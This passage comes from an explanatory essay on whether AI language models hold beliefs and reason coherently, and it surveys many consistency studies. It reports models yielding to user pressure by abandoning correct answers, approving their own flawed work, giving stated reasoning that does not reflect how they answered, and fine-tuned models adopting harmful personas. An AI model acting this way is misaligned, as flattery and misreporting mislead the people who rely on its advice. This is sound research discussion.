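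Even an honest model's probabilities may not be credences. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that different stages of training and different uses call for different and potentially conflicting probabilities. Suppose the evidence makes it 90 percent likely that Ms Lee can safely take B, but only 60 percent of people who write about such cases say that she can. A model that predicts text should give "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that aims to give the answer most likely to be correct should give "yes" nearly 1, because that answer is "yes". Only a model that uses its token probabilities as forecasts should give 0.9. A tester who sees 0.6 can't tell which of these purposes the number reflects.

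Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability in its answer. But Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner summarize, find this unreliable too, because the model generates its text partly at random and may state a different figure next time. Asking repeatedly and counting the answers doesn't solve the problem, since the count depends on settings the user controls. The assent measure is probably best understood as measuring how strongly a model leans towards one answer. That leaning is a credence only if it follows the evidence and not some other aim.

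### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of what it says. They train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict some fact from this activity. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that represented a square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information.

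Beliefs in general have been harder to find in models than representations of Othello pieces. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. After training on one set of statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently detected something that tends to accompany truth, such as being the kind of simple positive sentence that appears on Wikipedia. A pharmacist who relied on such a probe might conclude that the agent believes both that B is safe and that B is not safe, when the fault lies in the probe.

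Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate, meaning it tracks the truth, and coherent with the model's other such states. The same method should detect it across different topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. They hold that current methods of detecting beliefs don't meet this standard. This casts doubt on our ability to read a model's beliefs, but not directly on whether it has any.

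The coherence condition is reasonable only if it demands a fair amount of coherence and leaves room for failures. If a state had to fit perfectly with the others to be a belief, a model that contradicted itself would not count as a believer. No model could then have incoherent beliefs, and so none could be irrational.

### Do language models infer, or only associate?

Beliefs would bring a model under the norms of consistency, but inference also requires it to move from one belief to another in the right way. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the argument in *How LLMs Might Think*:

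1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

"Rational" here means that in most of the thinker's inferences, the premises entail or support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the first premise by arguing that if none of a supposed thinker's beliefs ever supported another, we would do better to deny that it thinks than to call it extremely irrational. They defend the second by claiming that a model could only reason from premises about the statistics of words. They think the fact that "harmless" often follows "drug B" doesn't support any conclusion about the drug.

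Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who marks an inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the student made no inference, and she is right on the main theories of inference. So if language models were irrational, they would still be thinking, but badly. This is right about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang were describing a creature that never gets anything right. Wright's suggestion that having beliefs involves broadly conforming to basic logic would support their view of such a creature. The second premise is easier to attack. As Millière and Buckner point out, if training can give a model states that represent drugs and not just the word "drug", then the premises it reasons from need not be about words. Facts about words can also be useful, since what careful authors write about a drug is some evidence about the drug.

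Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models infer because they suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate, as a person does when the word "unscrupulous" makes her think of lawyers. Such a model would have a mind but be arational, because nobody can fairly call an association unreasonable. The contrast between a toaster and a confused person leaves out this possibility.

They test for it by asking what kind of intervention changes a transition between two thoughts, building on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's idea that evidence changes inferences but not associations. Extinction and counterconditioning can both weaken an association. Extinction presents one item repeatedly without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the link, as when a dog that likes to leave the yard gets a shock each time it tries.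 If only these methods, and not reasons, change a transition directly, the transition is probably associative.

There are four main ways to change what a language model does, and Gottlieb and colleagues go through them in turn.

- More training on text: A model that has seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After training on all of Wikipedia, where the two words seldom occur together, it may write "peacefully". This is extinction.
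- Training on ratings: If raters give low scores to the reply "That's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. This is counterconditioning.
- Changing the settings: Raising the "temperature" makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. This affects its output without addressing any particular transition, rather like putting electrodes in somebody's brain, so it reveals nothing about how the transitions work.
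- Chatting: A user can tell the model something and watch it respond.

Talking to a model looks like giving it reasons. If a pharmacist tells the agent that the hospital has stopped drug A, it may withdraw its refusal of drug B. A model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a thinker can act for a reason only if she believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, they conclude that nothing a user says in a chat can become the model's reason.

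A less demanding idea is that a message might change the model rationally by directing its attention. But Siegel holds that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so to apply this idea we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that beliefs must be in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein instead look for representations in a model's activations, the patterns of activity that arise as it processes a text and change with every message. A man who can't form lasting memories could follow a doctor's explanation of why Ms Lee may now take B and raise a sensible objection, then forget everything by lunch. We would not say that he had only been associating ideas. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and it is unclear why a passing judgement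 couldn't be somebody's reason.

We may also be able to infer little about how a transition works from how it was learned. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained a small network to trace values through chains of variables in computer programs. The network first used shortcuts that depended on particular contents, then learned a procedure that worked for any names and values. The training consisted of the same gradual adjustments that Gottlieb and colleagues compare to extinction, yet it produced something much closer to following a rule. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce more than associations, but the task was artificial, so it doesn't establish that the pharmacy agent follows rules.

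### Reasoning as something a system does

Some researchers prefer to define reasoning without reference to beliefs. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour, namely the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, tries out steps, builds further steps on its own text and sometimes corrects itself. Children also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and adults often use a method successfully without understanding why it works.

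Kempt and Lavie don't claim that these models understand anything. They expect simulated reasoning to be brittle, because a model without common sense can fail to detect an absurd step, and one wrong step may invalidate everything after it. Experiments would have to test separately whether the written steps actually produce the answer.

Højer (2025) takes the opposite view in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Definitions of reasoning usually mention thinking logically and systematically, but Højer argues that a language model's apparent logic comes from regularities in its training data and that nothing in its design guarantees consistent answers. Nothing guarantees consistent answers from people either, and it would be the redescription fallacy to conclude from how models are trained that they can't reason.

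Højer offers a useful way to measure logical behaviour that doesn't assume the model has beliefs and would work even on an entirely arational system. A tester can reword a question without changing its logic and measure how far the model's probabilities shift, or supply the premises of a valid argument and measure how likely the model is to produce the conclusion.

Kempt and Lavie's definition of reasoning covers any system that solves problems by working through steps, so a system could satisfy it without having any beliefs. We could call such a system's reasoning successful or unsuccessful, in the deflationary sense, but we could not yet call the system irrational.

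Buckner thinks engineers have practical reasons to want more than this. In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he contrasted research that treats reasoning as a pattern of inputs and outputs with the philosophical tradition, in which a reasoner draws a conclusion because of how it construes the evidence. In the abstract, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, he concedes that the tradition may overintellectualize inference, but still recommends that designers look to its richer notion when they build agents that can better judge and adjust their own confidence.

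The pharmacy example shows why richer inference might be worth having. If the agent takes an entry in Ms Lee's record as evidence that she is on drug A, it can revise that judgement when the entry turns out to be two years old. An agent that goes straight from the entry to a refusal may have only the refusal to correct. This is a reason to build richer inference, but it isn't evidence that any current system has it.

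### Which thing has to be consistent?

Norms of rationality for an AI agent might apply to its trained weights, to a single conversation or to the character that the model presents. A pharmacy's agent, for example, uses a trained model that the developer may also supply to thousands of other businesses. The model runs in many separate conversations and presents itself in each as the same helpful assistant. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the difference between a model and its instances in a footnote and hope that it doesn't matter. But their argument about chatting depends on it, because the weights stay fixed during a conversation while the conversation changes with every message.

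The choice also determines which pairs of answers contradict each other. In the table, the question is always whether Ms Lee may take drug B, and the last row concerns whether B is safe in general.

| Two answers | Do the weights contradict themselves? | Does one conversation? | Does the character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and later "no" to the same pharmacist in one conversation, with no new information | Only if the underlying credences conflict | Yes | Yes |
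| "Yes" to one pharmacist and "no" to another, with the same records | Only if the underlying credences conflict | No | Yes |
| "Yes" to one pharmacist and "no" to another, because only the first supplied the doctors' letter | No | No | Yes, though each answer fits the information supplied |
| "B is safe" from a villain in a story, and "B is dangerous" from the assistant | No | No | No |

Opposite answers to the same question don't show that the weights are incoherent, because a single coherent state can produce both. Suppose the model's credence that Ms Lee may take B is 0.9 by the assent measure, and the software picks each reply at random according to its probability. If two pharmacists ask whether she may take it, the chance that their answers differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Nearly one pair of answers in five would conflict, even if the credences obeyed the laws of probability. A person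 who was 0.9 confident would say "yes" both times. To find a contradiction in the weights, a tester has to compare the probabilities themselves, as with the credences of 0.9 and 0.5 that added up to 1.4.

The weights also contain nothing about Ms Lee, whose details come from the pharmacy's records. If only the weights can have beliefs, the agent never believed that she was on drug A. It may have general beliefs about A and B, but the norms of rationality would not apply to any of its mistakes about her. That is hard to accept for a system whose purpose is to reach conclusions about individual patients.

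A single conversation is a better candidate for having beliefs about Ms Lee, since it contains both her record and whatever the agent has said about her. But this choice is too lenient, because an agent that told every pharmacist something different would count as consistent as long as it never contradicted itself to the same one.

Pharmacists who rely on the assistant reasonably expect it to give the same advice to everyone who supplies the same information, so in a pharmacy it is natural to require consistency of the assistant character. One might object that this character is only a manner of speaking and, like the villain in the story, has no beliefs of its own. But raters usually score the answers the model gives as an assistant. If their ratings can make truth a standard for anything in the system, they make it a standard for the states behind those answers, not for the villain's lines.

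Whether we attribute beliefs to the weights or to the conversation also affects what counts as a change of mind. Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms on updating beliefs, such as conditionalization, don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. When developers edit a model's weights to remove a false belief, the model isn't responding to a reason. This view is plausible for the weights. But they also say that people get evidence by learning from others in communication, and a pharmacist who pastes in the doctors' letter is communicating with the agent. An agent that reads the letter and still insists that Ms Lee is on drug A has ignored evidence if a conversation can have beliefs. If only the weights can have them, it hasn't, because reading the letter could not have changed what it believed.

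## How consistent are the answers of current AI systems?

Researchers can count a model's conflicting answers whether or not the model has beliefs. Several groups did so in 2026, and how consistent the models looked depended heavily on what the researchers varied.

### Rewording the question

"May Ms Lee take drug B?" and "Is it not the case that Ms Lee may not take drug B?" mean the same thing, though the second is harder to follow. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested models on logically related questions like these. They wrote 350 questions that need only simple logic, then four new versions of each. In one original question, the model is told that if it is raining then the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and must answer whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first statement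 with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another version uses a double negative. In a third, the question is whether the ground is *not* wet, so the correct answer becomes no. The fourth changes only the grammar.

In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested five models on these questions. They tested two of the models again at high reasoning effort, which makes a model reason for longer before it answers. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of families a model would get entirely right if every version were as easy as the original and the model's mistakes fell at random.

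| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Expected from random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

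Gu and Chen conclude that GPT-5.4-mini contradicts itself in about two fifths of families, each consisting of five versions of a question. But they count a family as inconsistent if any of the five answers is wrong. A model that is right 98.9 percent of the time would answer all five versions correctly about 94.6 percent of the time (0.989⁵), so it would fail about one family in twenty even if rewording did not affect its accuracy. Their measure also counts a model as inconsistent if it makes the same mistake in all five versions, even though its answers agree.

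In five of the seven rows, the model did better than random mistakes would predict, probably because its errors clustered in the same difficult families. Only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 at their default settings did worse. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap is far too large to dismiss, and it comes from particular kinds of rewording. The model answered both the original and the contrapositive correctly in only 72.4 percent of the families that included a contrapositive. The figure was 84.6 percent for double negatives and 98.7 percent for changes of grammar. These errors look more like trouble handling negation than like contradictory beliefs. The distinction would matter little to a pharmacist who got a wrong answer, but she could avoid much of the problem by asking simple questions.

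High reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's overall result and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. The larger model improved from 50 to 94 percent on stacked negatives but fell from 92 to 20 percent on questions about quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some". It answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. The key may have been too strict in places. In modern logic, "All the shop's tablets are white" doesn't guarantee that the shop has any tablets, so it doesn't entail that some of them are white. This could justify answering "cannot be determined" to such questions every time, but GPT-5.4 didn't do so. Gu and Chen's breakdown implies that it gave this answer to all five versions in at most five families of related questions. In at least 35 of the 40 families it failed, it therefore answered one version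 correctly and called a logically related one undecidable.

Gu and Chen built their questions from templates, so the results may not apply to questions phrased the way people normally talk. They also didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### Asking the same question again

Even a model with coherent credences may contradict itself by chance. It may also do so because a question is ambiguous and it reads it differently each time, or because it is indifferent but has to pick an answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude these last two explanations by using 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. The model could answer in its own words and say if it was unsure. If it said it was unsure every time, that counted as one position.

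They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if nobody could sincerely stand behind both. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then the effective number of positions is

e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Twenty compatible answers give 1, an even split between two positions gives 2, and a single dissenting answer out of twenty gives about 1.22.

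The sixteen ordinary models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic and including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. By a stricter measure, all 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 percent of the questions, depending on the model, so even the best model contradicted itself at least once on 6 percent of them. Occasional contradictions matter little in conversation, but a pharmacy that asks thousands of questions will encounter them.

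Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow material, called *fine-tunes*, were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code had about 2.4 effective positions per question. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Another had learned from harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier work reported that it had adopted Hitler's persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" The insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of arithmetic word problems, so the training may simply have damaged it. The Hitler model lost no points on that test but still contradicted itself.

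When a company adapts a general model to one job, the adapted model may be less consistent than the original. The evidence for this is limited, since most of the models studied were trained on deliberately bad or bizarre material.

The ordinary models' good scores are only limited evidence that they are consistent. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they admit that the answers they consider obvious are largely those developers already train models to give. They use their results to challenge a finding by Hägele and colleagues that random error makes up a growing share of models' mistakes as the models get larger and reason for longer. They report that most conventional measures show the opposite trend in the same data. They turned reasoning off for most of the models that offer it, and didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol or any model from Google.

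### Judging one's own work

A pharmacy might ask an AI agent to review a prescription it has cleared, but the review is of little use if the agent judges dangerous interactions by one standard when it decides and another when it checks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests for this without needing to know the right answers, by asking a model to produce something with a certain property and then asking the same model whether its product has that property. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. In another, Google's Gemini 2.5 listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a soccer pitch and then rejected its own list.

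They ran 3,951 tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and covered 491 concepts. They adjusted each score for chance by the formula

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

On a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 50 percent agreement, a model that agrees with itself 75 percent of the time scores 0.5. On average, models scored 0.89 when asked to recognize their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for their own invalid ones. Chance variation explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 92 percent of the outcomes matched the usual outcome for that test.

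Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were less safe when checked against a collection of physician-confirmed medical mistakes by AI models. Among models with equal scores on medical exam questions, one whose consistency was 0.1 higher had about 12 percent higher odds of repeating a confirmed mistake. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it depends on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

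A likely explanation is that some of these tests reward leniency. In one, the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own work. A model inclined to approve whatever it has written will appear consistent on this test, and it will also tend to approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. When Mancoridis and Hitzig removed this test from the score, the link with medical mistakes became much weaker. They acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate consistency from a general tendency to approve. Until somebody does, a pharmacist should not treat an agent's approval of its own clearance as a second opinion. The study predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether those models judge their own work more strictly.

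### Saying something without believing it

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what an assertion commits a speaker to. It uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942, about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, so it passes the test of joint consistency. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it.

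They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They told each model that a speaker called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Using 200 facts, they compared Moore's kind of sentence with ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). All the models except Haiku with reasoning turned on ranked the three kinds as people do, accepting Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions.

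The models responded to context as well as to familiar wording. In a second experiment, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and comment on it. She reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. This setting raised acceptance of such remarks by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. A pharmacy agent likewise needs to distinguish a pharmacist who vouches for an entry in Ms Lee's record from one who is only reading it out.

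Zheng and colleagues found inconsistencies when they asked models both what a person in a given situation might say and who might say a given sentence. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is unsafe. The Gemma models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and most of the Qwen models predicted that she would call it unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when asked who might say that sentence, the same models included someone in Robin's position. By Bayes' rule, if a person in some situation would never say a sentence, hearing it rules that situation out. With reasoning on, the models failed to rule out between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they should have ruled out this way, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, the range was 2 to 34 percent.

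Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working it out from what speakers do. As evidence, they point out that the Qwen models and Haiku often mention Moore by name in their written reasoning. The mismatch is better evidence, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The experiment concerns how models interpret other speakers, so it doesn't show whether a model asserts only what it believes. The researchers also didn't test any of the larger commercial models. They used Claude Fable 5.1 to draft the scenarios but didn't ask it the questions.

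### Betting against a model's forecasts

Bruno de Finetti's betting argument also provides a way to measure incoherence. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of future events and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting at those odds. They used ten checks. One compares the probability of a claim with that of its negation, another compares two wordings of the same question, and a third tests whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B). Testers can apply the method without waiting to see whether the events happen.

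If a model gives a claim the probability p and its negation the probability q, the trader's guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The formula gives zero when p and q add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it gives about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it gives about 0.057. The second value is higher because 0.01 is an extreme probability and the model's other answer implies 0.11.

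The reasoning model o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks on questions from prediction websites, and 56 percent of the checks that only reworded the question. Models with less coherent answers tended to forecast less accurately, but not reliably. Incoherence on the conditional probability check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting errors on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A model could pass every negation check by answering 50 percent to every question, but its forecasts would be useless.

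These models are now old, but Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen more, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 60 days of price changes for an unnamed stock and asked how likely various changes were on the next trading day. They divided the possible changes into four bands, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and asked about each event in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a trader dealing at these prices could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and profit whatever happened.

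Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked. If the figure is 0.02, one could make the whole set of forecasts coherent by changing each probability by at most 0.02. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with an average of about 0.002. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.199. For most purposes, an error of 0.2 percentage points is trivial, while one of 20 points makes a forecast useless. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

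Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B help explain the incoherence. Randomness contributed little, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Most of the added notes, in which the user mentioned things like having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70 percent, made the forecasts less coherent, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes in which the user felt optimistic about the stock or offered a gut feeling of 70 percent. A user's optimism might be weak evidence about the stock, but it could not justify incoherent forecasts.

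When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about all 14 events in one message instead of separately, the incoherence almost disappeared. In a pharmacy, the questions come separately, because different staff ask about the same patient in different conversations. Nobody has shown that the result holds for medical questions, or that the newer models in the study would improve as much.

### When a user objects

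Suppose the agent correctly tells a customer that she may not take drug B, and she replies, "Are you sure?" If the agent then says she may take it, it has probably yielded to pressure. If she instead produces a letter from her doctors, it should change its answer. A bare objection is usually weak evidence, and a model that gives up a well-supported answer because of one is not following its evidence. The line between pressure and evidence is not perfectly sharp, because a well-informed person's doubts are some evidence. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth *sycophancy*.

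*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OLMo-2 7B, abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones after an objection. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, received the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a free reply and then chose a final answer. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters initially answered 66.0 percent of 1,000 exam-style questions correctly. After the objection, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

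That benefit depended on how much the model could write. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy no longer improved. A tester who cuts replies short may therefore conclude that a model is merely unstable when it could have used the objection well with more room to write.

Whether objections help also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, objections raise accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below

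c ÷ (c + k).

For this model, the limit is about 76 percent. An agent that was right 95 percent of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would lose nearly 13 percentage points by abandoning right answers and gain only about 2 by correcting wrong ones. Its rates would probably be different, since the same Qwen3 model abandoned only 3.6 percent of its right answers on an easier set of questions. But the calculation shows why a tendency to reconsider can harm a good system even though it helps a mediocre one.

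Uncertainty doesn't explain all of this yielding, since the model abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9. A reply can also express agreement without changing the answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80 percent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers.

Other results are less encouraging than Lee's. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones. Limits on reply length might explain part of the disagreement with Lee, but nobody has shown this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) considered only questions that a model still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the options, as a check that it knew the answer. In all three models tested, wrong opinions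 repeated over several rounds overturned more of these answers than a single wrong opinion did.

To distinguish a model that yields to pressure from one that learns from evidence, a tester has to vary the reasons given as well as the pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) did this with four small open models. In one condition, the user only suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note with real evidence, and in a third, the user presents the same evidence as her own opinion. A good reasoner would resist the suggestion in the first condition and respond equally well to the evidence in the other two. *Who Flips?* (2026) instead removes the overt social pressure and varies only the argument and its supposed source.

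A low rate of yielding to objections is not enough, because a model can achieve it by never changing its answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) therefore scores concessions to valid and invalid objections together, using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Suppose one agent accepts 90 percent of valid corrections and 50 percent of baseless ones, while another accepts 50 and 10 percent. The theory's standard measure converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the position for baseless corrections from the position for valid ones, which gives 1.28 for both agents. They are equally good at recognizing a valid correction, and the second looks less sycophantic only because it is less ready to accept any correction.

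Lee's models are far smaller than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same rates can't be assumed to apply to them. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, for sycophancy in a broader sense than dropping a correct answer. It found that 94 percent of the failures came after the model's first reply, which suggests that tests with a single short exchange miss most of the problem. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the eight, but it also failed 26.4 percent of the scenarios in which the user deserved agreement or support, while none of the other seven failed more than 5.5 percent.

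## Do AI systems reach their answers by good reasoning, and for the reasons they give?

An agent could give a pharmacist the same answer every time and reason badly each time. Comparing its answers won't reveal this, so a tester also has to look at the steps that led to them. The steps may be unsound, meaning that at least one doesn't follow from what it relies on. They may also be low in faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer.

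An AI agent's stated reasoning can be sound but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. For example, an agent might refuse Ms Lee drug B because her file came first, then use her record to write a flawless argument for the refusal. Stated reasoning can also be faithful but unsound, as when an agent confuses milligrams with micrograms and its written steps show that confusion.

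### Proofs that a program can mark

No known program can reliably decide whether English prose proves its conclusion. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid this problem by having models reason in formal languages simple enough to explain in a prompt. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has fifteen tasks, in which models write proofs, check them or reconstruct missing parts. Most problems use symbols such as A1 and A2 in place of facts, so knowledge of subjects like medicine or history doesn't help.

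In the harder writing task, each basic step states that a claim follows from up to five others. A program accepts the step only if the claim does follow and the proof has already established the others. Many of the 300 problems encode puzzles, such as showing that three colours are not enough to colour a certain network so that linked points differ. Most of the 400 problems in the easier task involve no more than three basic claims, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false to consider.

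The table gives the results for nine of the 24 models tested. The fifth column is calculated from the counts that Arkoudas and Batzoglou report.

| Model | Easy proofs right | Hard proofs right | Planted errors found | Hard proofs with a step the model itself rejects | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 72% | 88% | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 53% | 64% | 19% | 0.62 |
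| Grok 4 | 85% | 48% | 60% | 27% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 46% | 83% | 41% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 44% | 75% | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 92% | 38% | 91% | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 37% | 60% | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 33% | 67% | 54% | 0.27 |
| o3 | 80% | 22% | 52% | 26% | 0.53 |

The scores for writing proofs come from lenient marking, which allows small slips such as a missing bracket. Under strict marking, GPT-5.2 falls from 98 to 84 percent on the easy problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 60 percent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are much better at finding an argument than at writing it out correctly. That seems fair, although their lenient marking also allows a model to confuse the two halves of an "and" statement, which a logic teacher might count as an error.

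On the hard problems, results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every problem of one type, but no model reached 40 percent on puzzles where the contradiction appears only from counting across all the premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think models handle chains of local steps well but miss totals that no single premise mentions. A pharmacy agent could add up a patient's doses if told to, so this weakness matters most when nobody has told it that there is a total to check.

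For the checking task, the researchers planted errors in 53 of 300 proofs. A model that approved every proof would have scored 82 percent, so the table counts only the faulty ones, and the model also had to locate the error. GPT-5.2 located the error in 64 percent of the faulty proofs, which is poor for a system that might check somebody else's reasoning. The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do considerably better.

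### Steps that a model rejects when asked

In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived "A15" from "A16 or A15". This is like reading that Ms Lee takes either drug A or drug C and concluding that she takes C. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived "A4" from "if A4 then A10" and "A10", a textbook fallacy. Yet when asked about its step separately, each model replied that the conclusion didn't follow and gave a counterexample.

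Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with the nine models in the table. They took one bad step from every hard proof that contained a logical error, 928 in all, and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. The models rejected every one and, on average, rated the questions between trivial and easy. A model that rejected every step it saw would have scored as well, but it couldn't have given correct counterexamples, as these models did, so they probably recognized the errors.

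Whoever offers a proof is committed to the validity of each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term "epistemic stability" for how well a model's judgements in one task respect what its judgements in another task rule out. They measure it by

stability = 1 − log(1 + 5x) ÷ log 6,

where x is the share of proofs that contain a step the model rejects when asked separately. The logarithm makes the first few conflicts count for more than later ones. GPT-5.2 had 58 such proofs out of 300, so x is about 0.19 and its stability is 0.62.

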